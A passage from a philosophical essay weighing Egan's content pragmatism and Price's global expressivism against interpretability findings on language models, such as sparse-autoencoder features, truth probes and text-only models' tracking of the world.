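Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies raise a different objection to Egan's view. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, they argue that neuroscientists cannot find vehicles without first assigning content. Researchers look for brain activity that correlates with something in the experiment, such as the appearance of a cue, and provisionally treat the activity as representing it. As they refine this guess, they may also change their minds about what the vehicle is. They may decide, for instance, that the vehicle is the timing of a cell's signals rather than their rate, or the activity of a population of cells rather than of one cell. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is too central to this work to be left outside the theory. They suspect that Egan's position will collapse into either realism about content or pragmatism about vehicles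 as well.

Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the cue is one of the objective facts that help determine content, not the content itself, and that its relation to the brain activity is part of the theory. She and realists disagree about whether such facts determine content completely, and she says Mace and Roskies do not address this. She also grants that a provisional label can guide a discovery, but denies that this makes the label part of what was discovered. Theorists want their theories to hold even in surroundings where the original label would make no sense.

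Research on neural networks includes cases that fit each side. To train a probe for truth, researchers must first sort statements into true and false, so the content comes before the vehicle, as Mace and Roskies say. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, finds its directions before anyone labels them. Templeton and colleagues found one direction that was active on a misspelled variable in computer code. It was not active on a typo in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector, and it was active when code divided by zero, so it did not detect only typos in code. They settled on the label "errors in code". They used the label to guide each test and revised it as they went, while the direction stayed the same, which is how Egan describes the process.

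Even so, content may affect which vehicles the autoencoder finds. Templeton and colleagues had no standard test for a good set of features. They relied on a training score, partly because good scores tended to go with features that people could interpret. The number of directions also matters. The 2024 post compared 22 safety-related features from an autoencoder with about a million directions to the published features from an autoencoder with 34 million, and found a related feature for only 7. As a reader replied, the published list was probably incomplete, so this is weak evidence that the other 15 had disappeared.

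Egan's answer about discovery is sound, but it leaves open whether the vehicles themselves depend on the researchers' choices. The model's activity certainly contains the bridge direction, and changing the activity along that direction has effects. But the activity also contains every other direction, and it is less clear that anything in how the model works makes this one a distinct unit.

### Several things called a feature

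The word "feature" makes this problem easy to miss. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use it both for something inside a model, such as a direction, and for something the model responds to, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The first is a vehicle and the second is a content. If researchers report that a larger autoencoder found more features, it may be unclear whether the model represents more things or the researchers have divided the same activity more finely.

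Even when researchers use "feature" to mean a vehicle rather than its content, they define it in incompatible ways. Barez and colleagues tie every feature to a concept, so nothing without content counts as a feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count any subspace of the activity as a feature, whether or not it means anything. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as the fundamental units of representation, which cannot be separated into simpler factors. Suppose a larger autoencoder split the bridge direction into one for the bridge as engineering and one for the bridge as a tourist sight. The original direction would still be a feature on the first two definitions but not on the third.

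Researchers call this feature splitting, and often treat it as a sign that they have not yet found the true set of features. Williams and colleagues doubt that a true set has to exist. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level, and the best way to divide a network may similarly depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs or detect deception. This comes close to the pragmatism about vehicles that Mace and Roskies predict. But Egan can accept part of this view, because organs are real even though they are made of cells.

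Joshi and colleagues interpret labels more cautiously. On their account, evidence of a given kind rules out some hypotheses but cannot distinguish among the rest. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Automatic labels that predict when a feature is active can score well even on random structure, while interventions, like the magnet, can distinguish between hypotheses that fit the same observations. On this view, a researcher's purpose may determine which tests to run but not their results. This supports Orlandi's claim that content can be indeterminate without depending on anyone's interests.

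### Translating activity into text

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet fully understands how large networks work, and some researchers no longer make a full explanation their main aim. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about one team's change of direction, favours tasks that researchers can test on today's models and that stand in for larger safety problems. Joshi and colleagues describe this shift as putting measurable results ahead of explaining a model's behaviour from its internals. Researchers have still built tools that translate internal activity into text.

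NeuronFeed describes one of these tools, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which train Claude to turn its internal activity into readable text. Barez and colleagues survey others, including LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to put activations into words. If these translations are good, one might conclude that the activity already had a meaning and that researchers have learned to read it.

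How much this shows depends on what counts as a good translation. An autoencoder has to recover the original activity from the text, but it could do that even if the text were false or misleading. An autoencoder that always wrote "the bridge" when the activity concerned San Francisco's landmarks in general could still recover the activity, as long as the part that reads the text had learned this pattern. A translation is better evidence if it also predicts something it wasn't trained to predict, such as what the model will do next.

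Even this would not refute Egan. Orlandi reports that Egan, in her book, compares attributing a belief to measuring a temperature. A thermometer reading of 20°C can be accurate and useful, though the air has no number in it and a different scale would give a different number. A translation might similarly place a model's state on a scale made of English sentences. Orlandi objects that it is unclear what would correspond to choosing another scale. We know how to convert between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but nobody has given a similar rule for descriptions of mental states.

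Researchers could test whether content depends on the researcher's purpose by training one translation tool to describe what caused a state and another to describe what the state will lead to, then comparing their texts. Egan says that "fly" draws attention to the causes of the frog's state and "frog food" to its effects, so she should expect the two descriptions to differ often. They probably would for features whose input-based and output-based labels already differ. If the tools agreed on most states, and still agreed when researchers trained them for other purposes, it would be hard to maintain that the content depended on the purpose. Until someone runs such a test, the success of translation supports only the view, which both sides already accept, that internal activity is systematically related to what people can put into words.

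Egan would also not be surprised that researchers can translate activity whose mechanism they cannot yet explain, because she thinks content often stands in for a theory they do not yet have. But a realist can reasonably ask what the translations get right in the meantime.

### How this differs from global expressivism

Someone can accept Egan's view and reject Price's. Egan takes the meaning of public language for granted. She says theorists prefer "fly" to Quine's alternatives, such as a temporal stage of a fly, because they write in ordinary language, which already has a word for flies. Her account of mechanisms doesn't require a particular theory of how that word gets its meaning. A representationalist could hold that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" refers to the bridge through a substantial causal relation, which explains what sentences containing the name mean, and still say that no such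 relation holds between the bridge and a direction in Claude's activity, so researchers have to assign the direction its content.

One can also accept Price's view and reject Egan's. Price agrees that internal states track things, and global expressivism allows evolution or training to give such a state a fully determinate content. On this combination, the bridge feature represents the bridge regardless of what researchers find useful to say, but the sentence "The bridge is red" still gets its meaning from what speakers do with it.

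A global expressivist explains every assertion by its use, including both "This feature represents the bridge" and "The device computes a sum". For the first sentence, that use includes how researchers apply it and what they conclude from it. This may sound like Egan's gloss, but Egan distinguishes the gloss, which partly serves the theorist's purposes, from the theory, which describes a mechanism. Her distinction is closer to the one local expressivists draw between describing the world and doing something else with declarative sentences, except that she draws it within cognitive science.

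## Arguments from network representations to the nature of assertion

Experiments on networks have consequences for a theory of assertion only if a further premise connects the two. This section sets out four attempts to supply such a premise or to show that none can be supplied. Only the argument that meaning needs no reference comes from a published paper, by Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa. The others are reconstructions, though philosophers have defended some of their steps.

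### Do a network's sentences inherit what its states represent?

A representationalist who has read about features for cities and capitals might reason as follows:

1. Trained networks contain states that represent things in the world.
2. The sentences a network produces express those states.
3. A sentence that expresses a representation has its meaning because it represents the same thing.
4. So a network's sentences are representational. People's sentences express their beliefs in the same way, so assertion in general is representational too.

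The argument works only if "represent" keeps one sense throughout. If it means tracking, the experiments give the first premise some support, but premise 3 becomes the claim that a sentence gets its meaning by tracking what the state behind it tracks, which Price denies. Brandom's example of a parrot shows why someone might deny it. A parrot trained to squawk "This is a carrot" whenever it sees one has a state that tracks carrots, and its squawk tracks them too. But the parrot can't infer that the thing is a vegetable or give a reason for thinking it is a carrot, so Brandom concludes that the squawk doesn't mean what the English sentence means. A representationalist may disagree about the parrot, but needs an argument that doesn't assume that tracking is meaning.

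If "represent" means having an inferential role, the route from Dallas to Austin supports the opening premise, and premise 3 becomes plausible. But the conclusion is then only that assertions have inferential roles, which Price himself says. To challenge his view, the argument would have to start with tracking and end with a relation that explains meaning, which would change the meaning of "represent" partway through.

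It is also unclear what it means for a network's sentence to "express" an internal state. When a network writes "The keys are on the table", it produces "are" because of a state that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural. If a sentence expressed every state that helped cause it, this one would be partly about grammar. Expressivists use a narrower notion for people. They hold that "cruelty is wrong" expresses disapproval because it is proper for speakers to say it when they disapprove. Applying this notion to a network would require saying when it is proper for the network to produce a sentence, and the answer might be "when a person would have written it".

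Even without these problems, the argument would cover only sentences whose associated internal states track something. It would not cover "seven is prime", and expressivists and realists disagree about whether it would cover "cruelty is wrong". So at best it would show that some assertions represent, which local expressivists already believe.

### Does content come before use?

A better argument concerns explanation, and doesn't depend on what a sentence expresses:

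1. People and good language models make many assertions that fit the facts, including in situations they have not met before.
2. The best explanation cites internal states with content, such as a state with the content that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.
3. These states have their content before anyone uses the sentences they help to explain.
4. If a state's content explains how someone uses a sentence, that content can't come from the use.
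5. So content doesn't come from use, and global expressivism has the order of explanation backwards.

Diego Lawler and Eleonora Orlando make a related objection about words. They argue that accounts of meaning based on use fail for proper names, natural kind terms and words like "I", so a theory of meaning still needs substantial reference. Price (2014), in *Representationalism Revisited*, agrees that whether an adequate theory of language needs substantial relations between words and the world is an important question. He also accepts that deflationists have to answer no.

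Price has a reply to the version about internal states. We can explain why a model correctly answers "Warsaw" by saying that one of its states has the function of varying with which city is the capital, and that this state leads to the word. Adding that the state *means* that Warsaw is the capital doesn't help us predict any further answers. The function also allows for mistakes, since a state can fail to do what training selected it to do. So premise 2 requires content where tracking seems to be enough.

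Premise 3 is weak for a different reason, at least for language models. "Before anyone uses the sentences" could mean before this particular answer or before people talked about capitals at all. The model's state existed before today's answer, but it exists because developers trained the model on a vast number of sentences in which people had already used the word "capital". If the state has content, that content came after extensive use by a whole community, which is the kind of use global expressivists appeal to.

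Frogs are better evidence for premise 3, because their visual states tracked things long before anybody spoke. A network that has learned to move objects around using only a camera could, in principle, be better evidence too. Suppose researchers then taught it the word "cup", and it needed only two or three examples because it already had a state for cups. That state would help explain how the network used the word, and no earlier use of words would explain the state. I expect Price would say that this is still only tracking, but he could no longer say that the use of words came first.

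### How much does the reply concede?

Price's critics can answer that he now accepts most of their position. They held that a tie to the world helps explain how people use ordinary descriptive talk but not moral talk, and Price agrees. Blackburn thinks that if an explanation of our talk about trees mentions trees and our causal contact with them, representationalism is right about that kind of talk. Knowles thinks that Price's norm of truth also needs support from tracking, and that anti-representationalists must either keep a hard-nosed naturalism that may not be coherent or accept truth as a norm and rely on a kind of argument that fits less well with naturalism.

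Price still refuses to call the tie "reference". Zhu argues that this disagreement is more than verbal, because the two sides explain content in opposite orders. Blackburn and Gibbard hold that the content of "tree" depends first on how the word is related to trees. For Price, Brandom and Williams, the content of every word depends first on its place among other claims, and causal contact with trees matters because it contributes to that place, for example by entitling someone who is looking at a tree to say that there is one.

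Blackburn illustrates his order with scientists, who try to agree with each other but first had to learn to run experiments and read the results. Their agreement carries weight because of that training. On his view, people agree about trees and chemicals because they each respond correctly to the same world. Global expressivists start with the need to agree, and bring in the world to explain why some disagreements get settled as they do.

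An experiment on a network seems unlikely to decide between these orders of explanation. Researchers could follow a model through training, as Yao and colleagues did for verb agreement, and find out whether a state starts to track trees before it has any inferential links. But what develops first need not explain what develops later. A toddler may say "dog" at the right moments before drawing any conclusions from it, and Brandom can say that the toddler doesn't yet mean *dog*.

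Researchers could also cut a state's inferential links and leave its tracking intact. The model might then still produce "tree" for pictures of trees but no longer infer that trees have roots. Blackburn might say that it had kept the core of the word's meaning and lost some knowledge about trees. Brandom would say that it was now only parroting the word. They would agree about what the model does but not about whether that counts as using the word.

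### Can a model do without reference?

Arai and Tsugawa argue in the other direction, from the success of language models to a view of meaning like Brandom's. They discuss models trained only on text, and their argument comes to this:

1. Such a model has contact with the world only through its training text, human feedback and what users type.
2. People can change all of these as they please, so nothing guarantees that the model represents the world.
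3. So it doesn't represent the world.
4. It uses language well all the same.
5. So meaning does not require reference.

They put the conclusion more cautiously, saying that language models may challenge traditional assumptions about meaning and that the question needs more empirical work. To support premise 2, they imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored". The model would then probably come to "believe" that apples are rainbow-colored.

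The example seems right, but premise 3 doesn't follow from it. No account of tracking requires a guarantee. Someone can tamper with a fuel gauge so that it always shows a full tank, but fuel gauges still track fuel. People can be misled too. A child who heard only lies about Australia would have many false beliefs, but they would still be about Australia. On Harding's account, a state must be capable of error to represent something, so a model that could be wrong about apples meets one of the conditions for representing them. Made-up facts in a model's output are consistent with its not representing the world, as Arai and Tsugawa hold, but they are equally consistent with its representing the world badly.

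The move from premise 2 to premise 3 also resembles the redescription fallacy, because it infers what the finished model does from how people trained it. Arai and Tsugawa mention this fallacy themselves, as a risk for people who say that transformers merely transform vectors.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) contrasts people, who infer a real fire when they see smoke, with a model, which predicts the word "fire" when it reads "smoke". This invites the same mistake, because it compares what goes on inside the person with what comes out of the model. A person's output may also be just the word "fire". To compare like with like, we need to know whether any state of the model between "smoke" and "fire" tracks fires, and we can't learn that from the training objective. The experiments on board positions, city locations and capitals give some reason to doubt premise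 3, though they don't prove that text-trained models track the world.

Even if a fluent model doesn't refer to anything on its own account, its fluency would show only that a user of words can get by without doing so, not that the words would have meant the same if nobody had ever referred to anything. A clerk who has never been to sea, but has studied thousands of ships' logs, might be able to fill in the missing entries of a damaged one. The clerk may do excellent work without tracking the weather on those voyages. But the clerk succeeds because sailors looked at the sky before they wrote, and the entries may mean what they do because of those sailors.

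The argument also may not help Brandom. Arai and Tsugawa explain that he distinguishes his own view, strong inferentialism, from hyper-inferentialism. Strong inferentialism counts the circumstances in which people apply a word, such as seeing something red, as part of the word's role, while hyper-inferentialism leaves perception out. Arai and Tsugawa grant that text-only models may fit only hyper-inferentialism, and that models which also process images could fit Brandom's own view. They don't think this matters for their analysis, but it matters a good deal if the success of text-only models is supposed to be evidence, because it would then support a theory that Brandom rejects. Williams could not accept that theory either, since his rule for "red" requires speakers to be reliable about what they see.

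Price would also object to the consensus theory of truth that Arai and Tsugawa propose for conversational models, in which human feedback acts as a community's sanctions and determines which answers are correct. On this theory, if Poland moved its capital and the raters had not heard, their feedback would make "Warsaw" the correct answer. As Knowles explains, Price thinks it makes sense to challenge even a whole community's standards. Price is also a deflationist who denies that truth is a substantial property, and defining truth as agreement among raters would make it one. The proposal is closer to the view of Richard Rorty, who did not think truth was a norm separate from justification.

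*Asymmetric Communication* is less vulnerable here because it doesn't deny that models represent things. Enough evidence of tracking would refute Arai and Tsugawa's premise, but no amount would refute the paper's claim that a world model is "a representation without a practice." The paper also considers an objection based on a design by Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks that AI systems need models of the physical world. In this design, the system is meant to discard details that don't help it with its task. Human meaning also depends on what matters in a situation, so a defender could say that such a system has the right kind of representation.

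The paper replies that an engineer has decided the system's task, and therefore what counts as relevant. This isn't enough by itself, because natural selection determined what was relevant for the frog, and teachers decide it for children. The important part of the reply is that people can question and change a standard of relevance, and are answerable to each other when they do. This point concerns social practice, and would apply equally to a system with a perfect model of the world.

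### Are mechanisms beside the point?

One could generalise this into an argument that interpretability research is simply irrelevant:

1. Probes and interventions discover what causes what inside a network.
2. What an assertion means depends on what it commits and entitles speakers to.
3. No fact about causes settles what anyone is committed or entitled to.
4. So nothing that researchers find inside a network bears on the nature of assertion.

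*Asymmetric Communication* comes close to this. It calls the belief that rich enough representations produce meaning a conceptual rather than an empirical mistake. It also discusses experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activity and the model can sometimes report it. The paper accepts the results but says they concern causes. On its view, no behaviour could show that a system has undertaken a commitment, because that depends on the system's position in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction it. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in that position.

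Even if premises 2 and 3 are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a fact can bear on a question without settling it. If it turned out that Ana was asleep in the car at the time she says she saw the bakery's sign, she would lose her entitlement to say that the bakery is shut on Mondays, even though her being asleep is a fact about causes. Williams's rule for "red" likewise makes speakers' entitlement depend on a reliable disposition, so on his theory what someone's visual system does is relevant to what they may claim, even though it doesn't fix what "red" means.

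Price can't use this argument, because it conflicts with his naturalism. In *Representationalism Revisited* he treats what is going on when people speak of "value" or "causation" as an anthropological question. One possible answer, representationalism, is that these words stand, or purport to stand, in substantial relations to things in the world. Price thinks this answer is wrong, but he treats it as one that an investigation of human beings could support or undermine. Brandom, who doubts that naturalism can account for norms, is in a better position to say that mechanisms are irrelevant.

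Price does restrict how we may put the question. He thinks we can't find out what "refers" refers to in the way physicists found out about light, a comparison that Lawler and Orlando suggest. "The word 'light' refers to a particle" and "The word 'light' refers to a wave" can't both be true. But suppose one theorist says that "refers" refers to the relation R\*, and another says that it refers to R\*\*. The first means that "refers" stands in R\* to R\*, and the second means that it stands in R\*\* to R\*\*. Both claims could be true, so the theorists are talking past each other.

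The same thing could happen in interpretability. Two teams might agree that a feature carries information about Warsaw and that training selected it for a certain job, but disagree about whether reference is the informational relation or the one created by selection. Further measurements of the feature would not show which team was right, because each would use its own theory of reference to interpret the claim that "refers" refers to one relation or the other.

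Price allows researchers to ask whether relations of this kind exist, and they can investigate this without first deciding what "refers" refers to. They can also ask whether a relation helps explain how a model or a person uses a word, and whether the same relation explains the use of other words. These are better questions to ask about a feature than whether it refers.

They also suggest that it would count against Price if a single relation between words and things explained how people use "tree", "seven" and "wrong" alike, because that relation would have the generality that representationalists claim for reference. The nearest thing to such a relation that researchers have found in a network is a general truth direction, but pushing activity along it made one model's factual answers slightly worse. The direction is also only a relation among a model's own states until someone shows what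 connects it to the world.

### Must local expressivists go global?

The concession about tracking also affects Price's case against local expressivism. Matthew Simpson has examined that case in most detail. Simpson (2023), in *Should expressivists go global?*, sets out the argument from deflationism like this, using "minimalism" about a concept for the view that it does no work in explaining language and thought:

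1. If minimalism is true of all representational concepts, then we can explain all language and thought without them.
2. Local expressivists are committed to minimalism about all representational concepts.
3. So local expressivists are committed to global expressivism.

Simpson rejects premise 2 because of tracking. Saying that "tree" tracks trees already gives a causal explanation of why people use the word when they do, just as the temperature explains a thermometer's reading. So nobody could accept that "tree" tracks trees and also think that tracking explains nothing. Blackburn and Gibbard count tracking as a kind of representation, and deflationism about truth gives them no reason to abandon it.

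Price could respond that tracking isn't a representational concept in his sense. He seems to reserve the term for concepts that apply very widely, the way truth applies to every kind of sentence and reference to every kind of name. That would rescue premise 2. But the conclusion would then only be that no such general relation explains all language and thought, and Blackburn and Gibbard never said that one did.

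Price's other argument extends the quasi-realist's explanation of moral sentences to sentences such as "Grass is green". Simpson replies that this explains at most why people have a sentence for expressing the belief that grass is green, not the belief itself. If a creature can have that belief only by tracking grass, the full explanation still includes tracking.

Price replies that if there were a further representational feature, quasi-realists would have left part of moral talk unexplained. Simpson finds two gaps in this reply. First, moral talk may not have the feature at all. For example, a belief about the weather should change to fit the weather, while a moral attitude might have more to do with changing the world to fit it. Second, both kinds of talk may have the feature for different reasons. Similarly, a duck and a wooden decoy both float, but we can explain why the decoy floats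 without mentioning feathers, even if our explanation of the duck mentions them.

I think these objections succeed against both arguments. Zhu discusses another of Price's arguments, which starts from the problem that past uses of a word fit more than one rule. Price concludes that no relation between a word and the world can fix the word's meaning without speakers' shared dispositions. If so, the meaning of "tree" depends on those dispositions just as the meaning of "good" does, and local expressivists have no special class of words to set apart.

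Blackburn answers that a community's past uses are just as limited as one person's, so adding more people doesn't help. He imagines someone who has lived alone on an island since birth, finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it. The islander's technique works reliably and can go wrong, which Blackburn thinks is enough for following a rule. A network that learns to solve the cube with an automatic checker is a similar case, although the islander has a purpose, whereas the network's developers chose what the checker would reward. Brandom would not accept either as a rule-follower, so the argument persuades only those who already think that rules need a community.

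Simpson concluded in *What is Global Expressivism?* that the most promising version of the global view is compatible with the local one, and that the debate is therefore empty. The later paper is more critical of Price. Even if the two sides use different words for the same distinction, the local view is stable, and Price set out to show that it isn't. Zhu agrees that Price's arguments should not convert a local expressivist, but denies that the debate is empty, because the two sides disagree about the order of explanation. Zhu seems right about this, since the two orders lead to different conclusions about real cases, such as a system that reliably picks out trees but can infer nothing about them.

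### Would tracking features supply the divide?

Even if tracking separates descriptive talk from other talk, interpretability researchers would not, in practice, find the boundary that Blackburn and Gibbard want by checking which words go with features that track something.

Moral words probably also go with features that track something. A model's state for "wrong" may well vary with what people condemn, and a speaker's use of the word varies with the speaker's own disapproval. So local expressivists have to say that descriptive words track what they are about and moral words don't, rather than that only descriptive words track anything. It is easy to say that "tree" tracks trees, but saying that "wrong" doesn't track wrongness requires a view about what wrongness is, if it is anything. Someone who thinks wrongness is a tendency to cause suffering can say that "wrong" does track it, though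 not very accurately. A probe can test whether a state varies with suffering, but not whether wrongness is a tendency to cause suffering.

The boundary also wouldn't separate describing from evaluating. "Seven is prime" tracks nothing in the environment, so it would fall on the same side as "cruelty is wrong", although few people would call it an evaluation. Simpson can accept this, since a local expressivist as Simpson defines one needs only some talk that representation explains and some that it doesn't. Other words would fall on both sides. Calling someone cruel says something about the suffering they cause and also condemns them for it, and a feature for "cruel" might vary with both.

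The boundary between words like "tree" and words like "wrong" may be especially faint in a model trained only on text. Such a model can track trees only through what people write about them, and disapproval only through what people write about things they disapprove of. Human speakers, whom Blackburn and Gibbard were writing about, can also walk up to a tree, so the contrast is sharper for them.

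### From models to human speakers

Results about models carry over most easily when they refute a claim about every possible system. For example, a text-trained model that tracked the positions of cities would refute the claim that nothing could do so without having seen any. Similarly, a model that used the word "capital" competently, but had no internal state that tracked capitals, would refute the claim that competent use requires such tracking. Neither result would show how people track the positions of cities or use the word "capital".

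A text-trained model could mislead us about the order of explanation between using words and tracking objects. Babies and other animals track objects without words, and people later learn many of their words by hearing them used for things in view. A model trained on text starts with sentences and acquires whatever tracking states it has from them. If we generalized from the model, we would conclude that use comes before tracking, but only because of how its developers trained it.

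Models also lack the need to cooperate that, in Price's view, gives assertion its point. A model may reproduce the whole pattern of claim, challenge and withdrawal because its training text contains it, even though the model has no stake in settling the disagreement. Similarly, Arai and Tsugawa find biological accounts of inferential norms hard to apply to models because models have no evolutionary history. So a model that treats moral and factual claims alike does not test Price's explanation of why people do.

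If a network can recover the relative positions of cities from text alone, then what people write about cities must vary with where the cities are. This is a fact about human usage that would be hard to establish by reading. Local and global expressivists both expect this variation for place names. A network can't show whether the variation explains what place names mean, but it could help measure how much such variation there is for different kinds of word.

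A person blind from birth is perhaps the closest human comparison to a text-only model. Most of us would say that the person's word "red" means what everyone else's does. A representationalist can explain this by pointing out that other speakers can see red things, and a global expressivist by pointing out that the person takes part in the same practice. A text-only model is in this position with every word. It can draw on sighted speakers' sentences, but it has none of the blind person's other senses, and whether it takes part in the practice at all is still disputed.
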